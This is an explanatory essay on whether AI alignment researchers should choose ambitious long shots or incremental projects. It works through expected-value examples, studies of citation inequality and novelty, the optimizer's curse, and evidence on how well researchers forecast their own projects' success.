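# Ambitious Long Shots and Incremental Research in AI Alignment

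## What separates an ambitious bet from incremental work

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the task as building and deploying AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. The institute also warns that methods that work on today's systems may not work on more capable ones. That risk is much of what makes choosing a project difficult. A researcher can improve existing methods that the next generation of AI may make useless, or look for something more fundamental that would still work on more capable systems but that she may never find. Each researcher has limited working years, and nobody knows how long the field has before the systems arrive for which the answers matter most.

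An ambitious bet, or long shot, is a project that is unlikely to succeed but would have a very large benefit if it did. Incremental work is likely to produce a modest, usable advance on existing methods or knowledge. In alignment, a long shot might be developing a mathematical theory of what it means for any agent, however capable, to have a goal. An incremental project might be adapting a test that catches one model giving dishonest answers so that it works on another model. Many projects fall somewhere between, and people who know the work well can disagree about which kind a given project is closer to.

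### A worked example

Suppose a researcher must choose between two three-year projects, each of which yields nothing if it fails. The safe project has a 90% chance of producing 1 unit of risk reduction, on whatever measure she prefers. The long shot has a 1% chance of producing 200 units.

A project's expected value is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The safe project's expected value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the long shot's is 0.01 × 200 = 2.0, which is more than twice as high.

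Variance measures how widely the possible payoffs spread around that average. If a project's payoff is *v* with probability *p* and zero otherwise, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*v*², which comes to 0.09 for the safe project and 396 for the long shot. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the payoff.

| | Safe project | Long shot |
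|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 1% |
| Value if it succeeds | 1 | 200 |
| Expected value | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 19.9 |

If the two projects succeed or fail independently, the safe one turns out better about 89% of the time, even though the long shot is better on average. The long shot turns out better 1% of the time, and both fail in the remaining 10% or so.

The long shot's lead is also fragile. With a payoff of 200, it has the higher expected value only if its chance of success exceeds 0.45%, because 0.0045 × 200 = 0.9. If the chance is 1%, the payoff has to exceed 90. Overestimating either the odds or the payoff by a factor of about 2.2 is enough to reverse the ranking, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell just by thinking whether an untried idea has one chance in 100 or one in 250.

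The example also assumes that failure does no harm, but a failed long shot might lead people to trust a safety method that does not work. If each failure set the field back by about 1.1 units, the long shot's expected value would fall to the safe project's.

A choice can be judged ex ante, by what people knew before the project began, or ex post, by how it turned out. The long shot fails 99 times in 100, but if 1% was a fair estimate at the start, choosing it was right ex ante even when it fails. By the same reasoning, a researcher who spends three years on a one-in-a-million chance has chosen badly even if she succeeds, because the project's expected value was 0.0002. Whether a past bet was wise depends on what the odds looked like at the time, and to whom, so a record of failure is weak evidence on its own.

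### Four properties under one word

In May 2026, Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the web forum LessWrong, that he wished the median AI safety researcher were much more ambitious in choosing problems. Braun works on mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. He thanked the people who had taken risks on ambitious directions that had not worked out, or had not yet, and said that jobs and funding push researchers towards less ambitious work.

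One of several people who replied was unsure what "ambitious" meant. Work called "ambitious interpretability" did not always seem ambitious to this commenter, who was sure that others would find the commenter's own examples pedestrian. The commenter suggested that ambition may be a matter of taste.

Calling work "ambitious" may partly reflect taste, but the word also covers four properties that need not occur together: low odds of success, a large payoff, slow feedback, and difficulty of evaluation. Braun wrote about all four. He praised directions that had not worked out, and he described ambitious work as an attempt on fundamental problems whose solution would bring a step change in people's ability to control AI. He also said that such proposals typically lack good short-term milestones and that funders find them very hard to evaluate.

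A project that will probably fail is ambitious only if success would bring a large benefit. Suppose a researcher tries a strange modification to sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break a network's internal activity into simpler pieces. The modification will probably fail, and if it worked, it would make the tools only slightly more accurate. Braun classes attempts at minor improvements to these tools as incremental, and the low odds would just make this one a poor project, unless it took very few resources to try.

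A large payoff can come with good odds. Few experiments of the twentieth century had more at stake than the 1954 field trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Smaller tests had already shown that the vaccine raised antibodies in children, so although the trial could still have failed, its chance of success was much better than one in a hundred.

Feedback can slow down even when the aim of the research doesn't change. This happened when Braun and his colleagues moved their experiments from toy models to real ones while pursuing the same agenda. Batches of runs on the toy models had taken less than an hour, but jobs on the real models took more than three, and the results were harder to score.

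A proposal can also be hard for outsiders to understand without being very risky, because the difficulty depends on their knowledge of the field rather than on the project's chances of success. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a British public funding programme, supports 15 small projects with budgets of up to £500,000, including one titled "End-to-End Verification for Constraint Programming". A reader who doesn't know that constraint programming is a way of searching for solutions that satisfy a list of conditions can't guess the project's chances, but a specialist can at least say what finishing it would involve.

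A project's expected value depends directly only on its odds of success and its payoff. Slow feedback matters because a researcher with a wrong idea finds out late, and if the project is also hard to explain, other people's estimates of its odds become unreliable. Calling a project ambitious because it is slow and hard to explain gives no reason to think its payoff would be large.

### What Braun and his critics disagreed about

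Braun came to think that he had bundled two groups together. The first is people who give up money and outside credibility to do research they believe is valuable, whether ambitious or incremental. He said that thanking them is uncontroversial. The second is people who aim at the fundamental problems. He expected disagreement about this group because people differ over the expected value of ambitious and incremental work, and he guessed that he saw a larger gap between the two than his main critic in the thread did. His examples of ambitious work with high expected value were some mechanistic interpretability, deep learning theory (which tries to explain mathematically why neural networks learn what they learn), agent foundations (mathematical research on goals, decisions and reasoning in idealised agents) and Steven Byrnes's work on AI that resembles the human brain.

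The critic was open to long shots and, judging by what was known at the start, was glad that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit known for theoretical work, had pursued its agenda. But the critic could not think of any ambitious direction that the safety community should encourage more strongly, and thought LessWrong's readers were too enthusiastic and credulous about new ones. The critic also thought mechanistic interpretability had probably harmed the field on balance, because its researchers could have done more useful work instead.

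In terms of the worked example, credulity means overestimating the odds. If enthusiasts put a direction's chance of success at 1% and the true chance is 0.4%, its expected value is 0.8 and the safe project is the better choice. Two careful people could differ by 0.6 percentage points and reach opposite conclusions about how a field should spend its time. Nobody in the exchange gave odds for any direction on Braun's list or counted how earlier ones had fared, so the thread shows what experienced people believe but gives little evidence about who is right.

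The critic appreciated that people had tried agent foundations in the past but was not excited about encouraging more people to try it now. These views are consistent, because each serious attempt that fails is a reason to lower the next one's estimated chance of success. It may not be worth adding an eleventh researcher to a direction even if the first ten were justified. Defenders can answer that the first ten researchers would be expected to fail at a hard problem, so their failure lowers the odds only slightly. Which side is right depends on how surprising the failures were, which varies by agenda.

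Braun and the critic also disagreed about what deserves praise. The critic wanted Braun to thank people only for pursuing directions he was glad they had tried, at least given what was known at the time. Braun wanted to honour people's courage even where many others could see at the time that the work would lead nowhere, so long as it was unlikely to do active harm. Such a project was a bad bet in expected value if those onlookers were right, but it may have been a good one if the researcher knew something they did not. Praise for courage alone does not distinguish the two cases, and a field needs to distinguish them if it wants better bets as well as more of them.

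The critic agreed with Braun about jobs, since many of them are at AI companies, which steer people towards the problems that matter at present. But the critic disagreed about funding, pointing out that Byrnes has it, and a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety, could quickly recall about $40 million in recent grants for one kind of ambitious work. Another participant still considered the funding incentives badly broken. Braun then narrowed his claim. He wrote that all the directions on his list had some funding, though people like Byrnes could earn far more elsewhere. He added that he would expect a bias against ambition in probably any research field, because projects without early milestones are hard to judge.

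One commenter suspected that the most opaque proposals are hard to judge because perhaps only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate them, and these people tend to have strong opinions and favourite directions of their own. The commenter was 80% confident in this account but had never been present for a decision on such a proposal.

The commenter who had questioned the meaning of "ambitious" also said that people with ambitious programmes tend to have less research experience, and that good ambitious research is harder to do than good research with more modest aims. If that is right, the 1% in the example depends on the researcher as well as the problem. A novice might have a 0.3% chance of success with the long shot and a 70% chance with the safe project. The expected values would then be 0.6 and 0.7, making the safe project the better choice instead.

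Another participant made a similar point about Braun's opening wish, arguing that the median safety researcher is probably new to the field, perhaps new to research, and should not be much more ambitious. The participant would probably have agreed if Braun had meant the median hour of research, weighted by experience. Braun conceded most of this. He said that his sentence about the median researcher was a rough guess, and that narrowly scoped projects have high value, especially for beginners, as long as people notice that they are choosing them and know why.

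The reply furthest from Braun's view came from a commenter who argued that trying to be more ambitious often makes research worse, because people who insist on a big target pass over interesting directions that they don't yet know how to scale up. This commenter preferred to encourage creative and beautiful research, and gave two examples, both from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a research scientist at Anthropic. The host of his MIT talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator* (2025), introduced him as the originator of diffusion models, a technique now common in image generators. Diffusion models fit the argument well, since Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors published the idea, which borrowed from thermodynamics, in 2015, and other researchers took about five years to make it competitive. However, they are a success picked out in hindsight, and curious ideas that never scaled are less well known.

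*Three thoughts on "high-risk" research*, from the Good Science Project, makes a related argument about American science. Discoveries are by nature unanticipated, so nobody can propose one to a funding agency and no panel can review it. Scientists make them by diverting part of the money for a straightforward project to test a new idea, and if the idea fails, they may be unable to continue even the straightforward project. On this account, a grant that everyone involved considers incremental can fund a long shot. Nobody can estimate the odds or payoff of an idea nobody has had yet, so a comparison of 0.9 with 2.0 can only rank planned research.

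## How unequal research payoffs are, and whether ambition buys the large ones

The long shot in the worked example came out ahead because a success was worth 200 units, compared with 1 for the safe project. Those numbers were illustrative, and real research resembles them only if payoffs differ enormously between projects and the large payoffs come from the ambitious ones. People who study science have tested both claims, mostly by counting how often later papers cite a paper.

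### How heavy tails arise

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme outcomes make up much of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height. The richest people own millions of times as much as a typical person, while the tallest person on record was less than twice as tall as average.

One common explanation is that some outcomes depend on factors that add up and others on factors that multiply. Suppose the value *V* of a project depends on *n* independent factors, such as the researcher's skill, the time available, the choice of problem and luck. If the factors add,

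*V* = *F*₁ + *F*₂ + … + *F*ₙ,

then *V* roughly follows a bell curve, provided there are many factors and none dominates. This is the central limit theorem. If the factors multiply,

*V* = *F*₁ × *F*₂ × … × *F*ₙ, and so log *V* = log *F*₁ + log *F*₂ + … + log *F*ₙ.

Now the logarithm of *V* is the sum, so log *V* roughly follows a bell curve. *V* itself then has a lognormal distribution, with a long tail of very high values.

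Suppose there are four factors, each equally likely to be 1 or 3, which gives 16 equally likely combinations. If the factors add, the best combination is worth 12 and the average is 8, so the best one accounts for 9% of the total value of all 16. If they multiply, the best is worth 81 and the average is 16, so the best one accounts for 32%.

If *V* is lognormal and σ is the standard deviation of log *V*, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. The top 1% of projects account for a share Φ(σ − 2.33) of the total value, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The table applies these formulas to the product of four factors. "Doubling" means that a factor one standard deviation above its typical level is twice that level.

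| Distribution of project value | Share held by the top 1% | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 15% of the mean | 1.4% | 1 |
| Four multiplied factors, each doubling (σ = 1.39) | 17% | 2.6 |
| Four multiplied factors, each tripling (σ = 2.20) | 45% | 11 |

In the last row, 86% of projects are worth less than the mean. A researcher could work for years in such a field and see mostly results far below average.

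Multiplication is a plausible model of research because one bad factor can waste the others. A very skilled researcher who works on a problem that doesn't matter will produce little of value, and so will one who has the right problem but no time for it. But we can't infer from the model how large σ is in alignment, and depending on σ, the top 1% could hold a tenth of the value or nearly half of it.

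### From heavy tails to a choice of project

The case for ambition that people build on this idea has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The impact of research is heavy-tailed.
2. The projects that reach the tail are mostly ambitious ones.
3. People can recognise these projects beforehand.
4. Therefore researchers should choose them.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, described a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum after a public debate with Ben Pace about careers in AI policy. Pace argued that the impact of small groups has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, and that people should therefore make a significant effort to shift towards high-variance strategies. Ngo disagreed with both points to some degree. He wrote most of the post and acknowledged that it gives his side more space.

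A heavy tail in research payoffs is a reason to prefer ambitious projects only if they produce the very large payoffs more often than incremental projects do, and if researchers have some way to tell beforehand which projects will produce them.

### Unequal people and unequal projects

People often support the first premise by pointing out that a few researchers produce much of what matters. That could be true even if the choice of project made no difference. If every project by one researcher were worth 10 units and every project by anyone else were worth 1, impact would be very unequal, but nobody would have more impact by switching projects.

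Sinatra, Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds of inequality in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper received within ten years of publication. Citations per paper were roughly lognormal, with a variance of 1.05 on the logarithmic scale. By the formula above, the top 1% of papers would hold about 10% of all citations, which is less unequal than either lognormal row in the table.

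Their model treats a paper's impact as *Q* × *p*, where *Q* is constant for each scientist and *p* is a potential that varies from paper to paper. On a log scale, *p* had a variance of 0.93 and *Q* a variance of 0.21, and the two were uncorrelated. About 82% of the variance was therefore between papers by the same scientist, and the rest was between scientists. A scientist one standard deviation above the typical *Q* gets about 1.6 times as many citations for a given *p*, while a paper one standard deviation above the typical *p* gets 2.6 times as many.

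So for these physicists, the inequality was mostly between projects. That supports the first premise, but *p* includes everything that differs between one person's papers, such as the problem, the popularity of the topic and accident. Sinatra and colleagues call it luck, and their model doesn't show how much of it comes from ambition. The sample also leaves out people who left physics early and projects that never led to a paper.

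The differences between scientists still matter. According to the model, a scientist with a *Q* of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect the best one to reach 30 citations. With the same output, a scientist with a *Q* of 10 can expect their best paper to reach 250 citations. Doubling the number of papers adds only about seven citations to the first scientist's best paper, but more than 50 to the second's. If alignment research works similarly, extra attempts at a big result are worth much more when strong researchers make them.

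### Citations and safety

Citations are a poor measure of how much research improves safety. A highly cited paper may make no difference to any AI system, and a company may prevent an accident with a method that never appears in a paper. Citations also attract more citations, because people find papers through other papers' reference lists. A paper can therefore collect far more citations than another that was nearly as good.

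Ngo made a related objection, arguing that success in general has become much more heavy-tailed but impact may not have, because someone else would often have done the same thing. If Google had not won the search market, Yahoo would have, and without Newton, the world would still have got calculus from Leibniz. On this view, the impact of a discovery comes only from having it sooner than the next person would have found it.

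In alignment, even a two-year delay could matter a lot, because a method may arrive too late for the systems it was meant for. The question of who else would do the work may even favour ambitious research. If five teams are working on the obvious next step, losing one delays it very little, but if only one person takes an idea seriously, without them it might not be developed for another decade.

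Reductions in risk also have a ceiling, unlike citations. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, no project can lower it by more than 10 percentage points. The best projects could still reduce risk far more than typical ones, which may lower the chance by only a tiny fraction of a point. Nobody has measured how safety impact is distributed across projects, and the citation data only make it plausible that it varies a lot.

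### Whether unusual projects reach the tail

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, compared the rewards of cautious and risky projects in biomedicine and chemistry. They used almost 6.5 million abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking any two that had appeared in the same article. They classed articles as "repeat" if they contained only known links, "new" if they contained at least one new link between known chemicals, and "jump" if they introduced at least one new chemical. Repeat articles received 8.38 citations on average, new ones 11.00 and jumps 12.90.

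Those are averages for published articles, and a project that fails may never lead to one. Allowing for failures, a jump has the same expected number of citations as a repeat project when

*p*(jump) × 12.90 = *p*(repeat) × 8.38,

which gives *p*(jump) = 0.65 × *p*(repeat). The same calculation for new projects gives 0.76. If 90% of repeat projects succeed, for example, at least 58% of jumps have to succeed as well. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that the success rates were so close, and concluded that the extra citations do not make up for the extra risk. They had no data on failures, though, so this conclusion depends on their guess about the success rates.

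A successful jump earned, on average, only about 1.5 times as many citations as a successful repeat project. With payoffs that close together, no project with a 1% chance of success would be worth choosing. However, an average is a poor guide to the largest payoffs, and citations varied more for the rarer strategies. Articles by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes introduced new chemicals, and new links within established clusters of chemicals, more often than ordinary articles did. Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists take risks in the hope of this kind of recognition.

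A researcher choosing a project needs to know how likely a long shot is to succeed, but the prize data show only how often winners had taken one. If 1,000 scientists took long shots and ten won prizes, those ten could account for every prize awarded even though the other 990 long shots had failed.

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and three co-authors looked for novelty in how 17.9 million papers combined earlier work. They listed every pair of journals in each paper's references and called a pair atypical if it occurred less often than it would if the citations were shuffled at random. A paper had "unusual pairs" if the pair at the 10th percentile of its list was atypical, and its median pair determined whether it was conventional or unconventional overall. The table gives the percentage of papers from 1990 to 2000 that became hits, meaning that they were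 in the top 5% by citations after eight years.

| | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional half of papers | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional half of papers | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers with unusual pairs were hits more often in both rows. But papers that were unusual throughout did slightly worse than papers that were conventional throughout, and impact was highest at the 85th to 95th percentile of conventionality. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) reproduced the relationship between atypical combinations and impact in another database, with almost 38 million papers.

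This pattern fits Ngo's distinction between high-impact goals and high-variance strategies. He wrote that a startup with a crazy idea should probably not carry it out in crazy ways. Similarly, an alignment researcher could work on a fundamental problem using well-tested methods, and Uzzi's results give some reason to think this works better than being unconventional about everything.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) studied the risk of novel research in *Bias against novelty in science*. They scored 1,056,936 articles from 2001 on whether they cited pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of articles contained any new pair. "Highly novel" articles, the top 1% of their field by this score, had a 15% wider dispersion of citations over 14 years than articles with no new pairs. They also had 40% higher odds of being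 among the 1% most cited in their field and year.

If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming such a hit, a highly novel one has a 1.4% chance. That advantage is small, and novel papers are rare. Even if every article with new pairs had the full 40% advantage, these articles would supply only about 15% of the hits. To the extent that new combinations indicate ambition, this is evidence against the premise that the tail consists mostly of ambitious projects.

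Novel papers also took longer to attract citations. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top-cited in their first three years and more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage. Foster and colleagues counted citations over only three years, so they probably underestimated how many a successful jump eventually receives. The same problem may affect *Triadic Novelty* (2025), which reports no significant relationship between introducing a new topic and citations over five years.

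The answer also depends on how success is measured. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) uses Uzzi's scores but measures how disruptive papers are, which roughly means how often later authors cite a paper without also citing its sources. Mixed papers were the most likely to be highly cited, but the most atypical papers were the most likely to be disruptive. Anyone who wants alignment to take a new direction may care more about disruption.

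The results of other studies are mixed. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) finds that papers with high "temporal novelty", roughly those close to a moving research frontier, were nearly twice as likely as others to reach the top 1% by citations. But this group includes papers in areas the study labels "Trendy", and joining a trend is not much of a long shot. Ke and colleagues describe older work on patents by Lee Fleming, who found that citations to unfamiliar combinations varied more but were lower on average. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), academics' share of novel papers rises after tenure while their share of hits falls.

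### Whether anyone can measure novelty

All these results depend on measures of novelty, and those measures are in dispute. *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators* (Shibayama, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with what 2,226 authors said about their own papers. Uzzi's measure had no significant relationship with whether authors called their work novel (odds ratio 1.06, *p* = 0.24). It better predicted whether they thought others could easily replace their work (1.33). The best predictor of self-reported novelty was a measure of how much a paper's text differs from that of earlier papers (1.33). Respondents may have overrated their own work, and only 9.3% of the people invited replied.

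The team also compared Nobel laureates' papers with others from the same journal and year. The odds ratio was 1.39 for rare combinations of journals and 5.60 for new combinations of phrases. The strength of the apparent link between novelty and great success therefore depends on how novelty is measured. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) also finds that a measure based on text matches experts' judgements better than Uzzi's does.

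If the errors in Uzzi's and Wang's measures are random, the true relationship between novelty and hits is probably stronger than the one they found, because random errors make real differences look smaller. Shibayama and colleagues also say that current indicators are poor at identifying papers that contradict the mainstream view of their field. Some ambitious alignment agendas do contradict it, so we may learn little about them from the large citation studies.

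### Recognising the tail beforehand

A researcher can benefit from trying to pick the most valuable projects even if she isn't good at it. Suppose project values have the distribution in the last row of the first table, and she ranks many possible projects by guesses that correlate at only 0.3 with the logarithm of their true value. If she picks from the top tenth of her list, the average value is 2.7 times that of a random pick. With the bell curve in the first row, guesses of the same quality would gain her about 8%. This may be the best reason to take heavy tails seriously when choosing a project, but it applies only if her guesses are better than chance.

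Sinatra and colleagues' results suggest that consistent skill at picking high-potential projects is limited, at least in physics. A scientist with this skill would publish better papers throughout her career, and the model would give her a high *Q*. Differences in *Q* account for only 18% of the variance, and that figure also includes the effects of differences in research skill, resources and reputation. The results do not rule out that all the scientists in the sample share a talent for choosing projects.

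A scientist's recent papers also don't predict when their most-cited one will come. Sinatra and colleagues found that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of a scientist's publications. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. When the team shuffled the papers within each career, the timing of the most-cited one looked the same as in the real careers. Most scientists did publish their most-cited paper in their first 20 years, but the number of papers they wrote each year explained this.

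Reviewers have trouble separating novelty from quality even when the paper is in front of them. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, asked reviewers to score the novelty of submissions in 2022 and 2023. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) selected papers with very high or very low scores on which the reviewers agreed. The technical novelty score matched the acceptance decision in 93.5% of cases, and the empirical novelty score matched it in 97.0%. One AI system seemed to predict the novelty scores well, but it did not do so among accepted papers alone. It also failed to detect that a paper lacked novelty when Liu and Zhai put an exact copy of it among the earlier work.

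The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, which Coefficient Giving co-hosted, was a larger test with more encouraging results. More than 41,000 experts rated the novelty of 37,480 recent papers, and 30 teams built tools to predict the ratings. Anajama (2026) reports in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project* that the closest match came from an AI system that reads each paper's full text and references. The co-head of the British government unit behind the challenge said a computer could detect the experts' consensus more reliably than a given human could. Experts must therefore agree about novelty to some extent, although they may all be wrong about which papers will matter.

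Those experts were judging finished papers, while a researcher choosing a project has only a question and perhaps a plan. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) is closer to this situation because it tests AI judges on research questions alone. The judges strongly preferred questions written by AI models to questions from real papers, but experts in the relevant fields preferred the real ones, which they found broader and less obvious. An alignment researcher who asks a model which of her ideas is boldest may therefore get a confident answer that specialists would reject.

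### When the harmful outcomes are also extreme

The harm from a safety project could be extreme too. A failed method can create misplaced trust, and a project might also discover something that makes AI more capable before anyone can control it. Incremental work can lead to such discoveries too, but a project that aims to change a whole field has more scope to harm it.

A small chance of disaster can cancel the advantage of a long shot. If the long shot in the worked example also had a 0.5% chance of doing 220 units of harm, its expected value would fall by 0.005 × 220 = 1.1, making it equal to that of the safe project. The field's history would be a poor guide to whether such a risk existed. Among 100 independent projects with these odds, there would be a 61% chance of no disasters and a 37% chance of no successes.

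## How well researchers judge the odds of their own projects

If the long shot in the worked example has a 0.3% chance of success instead of 1%, its expected value falls to 0.6, below the safe project's 0.9.

Small errors in estimating each step can compound into a difference of that size. Suppose the long shot needs five steps to work, and each has a 40% chance once the earlier ones have worked. The project then has a 0.4⁵, or about 1%, chance of success. If each step really has a 31% chance, the project's chance falls to about 0.3%, so overestimating every step by nine percentage points is enough to reverse the choice.

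### Picking the best-looking idea

A researcher whose estimates are too low as often as too high will still tend to overrate the project she picks. Suppose she compares ten long shots whose true expected values average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Her estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The estimates therefore spread more widely than the true values, with a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

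The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So her favourite will typically look as if it is worth

0.5 + 1.54 × 0.5 = 1.27,

which is well above the safe project's 0.9. On average, its true expected value is only 0.78. It came first partly because it was a good idea and partly because she happened to overrate it.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results, but the main pattern remained. The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

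Their remedy is Bayesian. It pulls each estimate towards the average for ideas of the same kind:

corrected value = *m* + *w* × (estimate − *m*), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

Here *m* is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of the true values and *s* is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example, *w* is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36, so the favourite's corrected value is 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.77 = 0.78, and the researcher should take the safe project.

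The correction can also change which long shot looks best. Suppose she estimates one idea at 1.2 with the usual error, and a stranger idea at 1.5 with an error of 0.9. The first estimate shrinks to 0.75, while the second shrinks to 0.6 because its *w* is only 0.1.

To use the formula, she needs values for *m* and τ. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate the average and spread from the options themselves, and it works best when there are many similar ones. Smith and Winkler used this method, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a correction of this kind on experiments at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods did.

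Alignment has no such supply of similar experiments. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly, and that expressing all uncertainty as precise probabilities is a mistake. This matters in the example because if *m* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the favourite would shrink only to 0.97, and the long shot would still be the better choice. But leaving the estimate uncorrected means assuming that her errors are tiny compared with the real differences between ideas, which is hard to believe about long shots.

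### Planning from the inside

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. People who take this "inside view" forecast from the details of their own plan. An outside view starts from how often similar projects have succeeded (the base rate).

Daniel Kahneman once assembled a team to write a school curriculum, and its members expected to finish in about two years. One of them, Seymour Fox, knew of similar teams. When Kahneman asked about them, Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Fox hadn't used this knowledge in his own forecast. The team took eight years. Kahneman wrote in *McKinsey Quarterly* that it was surely a fluke for a forecast based on similar teams to be so accurate, but that a well-chosen reference class gives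 a roughly correct estimate.

The same neglect can affect very large projects. Collins reports in *The outside view* that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%. A researcher with a new approach to alignment may find it harder than a rail planner does to judge her odds, because she can always explain why earlier attempts were different, though the people who made those attempts could probably have done the same.

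### Who ends up doing the project

Overestimates also arise when many people consider one idea. Suppose 100 researchers each estimate the odds of a long shot whose true chance of success is 0.3%. Their median estimate is right, but individual estimates vary, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. Anyone who puts the chance above 0.45% prefers the long shot to the safe project.

About 28 of the 100 researchers will start work on the idea, and their average estimate of its chance of success will be 0.74%, about 2.5 times the true figure. So an outsider who asks the people working on the idea will hear only from those who overrated it.

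In *Overconfidence*, Collins describes an experiment in which too many participants entered markets that looked easy and too few entered ones that looked hard. Researchers may therefore be too reluctant to attempt long shots, even if those who do are too optimistic.

### Forecasts compared with results

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. On average, they gave their own business 8.1 chances in 10 of succeeding and similar businesses 5.9. A third put their own chances at 10 out of 10. Poorly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones. Earlier studies had found that 50% to 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years.

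That gap overstates the error somewhat, because an owner who sells a business hasn't necessarily failed. The median owner had also been in business for a year when surveyed, and people often talk up a choice after making it. So the survey doesn't show what the owners believed when they decided to start.

Two studies collected researchers' forecasts about their own work before the results were known. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the leaders of 740 newly registered trials. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) asked authors to predict whether NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, would accept their papers. The table gives average forecasts for the trials and the median forecast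 for the papers.

| Event | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trial has a positive main result | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Trial recruits all its planned patients | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| Trial finishes on time | 72.2% | 13.4% |
| NeurIPS accepts the paper | 70% | 25.8% |

The NeurIPS authors were this optimistic even though the question included the conference's recent acceptance rate of about 21%. Forecasts up to 35% were fairly accurate. Above that level, papers with higher forecasts were not accepted more often.

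Benjamin and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The trial leaders scored 0.25 on their main results and 0.52 on finishing on time. But when a trial with a positive result was compared with one without, the positive trial had received the higher forecast about 76% of the time. As a group, the leaders could tell better prospects from worse ones, although their forecasts were too high. Only 104 trials had main results by then, and only 17% of the invited leaders had replied.

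Researchers also seem to be fairly good at ranking their own papers. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), Su, Collina and colleagues had 1,342 authors rank their own submissions to ICML, another machine learning conference. Over the next 16 months, the papers authors ranked first received twice as many citations as those they ranked last, and the rankings predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors may promote their favourites more, though the result held after the team accounted for self-citations and early online posting.

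These authors were judging finished work, whereas Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested something closer to choosing a project. They gave 25 researchers who work on language models pairs of ideas on five topics, including alignment, and asked which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The majority vote of five experts was right for 22 of 45 pairs, about what chance would give. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each answer, and 45 pairs is too few to rule out modest skill. Still, if specialists struggle to tell which of two fully specified methods will work better, there is little reason to trust the odds they give for a research programme with no agreed method.

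### Odds that alignment researchers have published

Paul Christiano gave unusually specific odds in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced his return to the Alignment Research Center as executive director. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for how trained networks behave. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

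Christiano wrote that he was passing up many other options to lead ARC, so the optimizer's curse could apply to his estimate. If nearly all the benefit depends on the ambitious goals and their true chance is 3%, the reduction falls from 0.4 percentage points to 0.12. But he can draw on decades of combined thought by himself and his colleagues. He also defined the goals in some detail, which makes his forecast easier to check than most.

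Even so, one result will barely test Christiano's 10% estimate. If ARC fails, the result will favour someone who said 1% over Christiano by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.90, but if it succeeds, the result will favour Christiano by ten to one.

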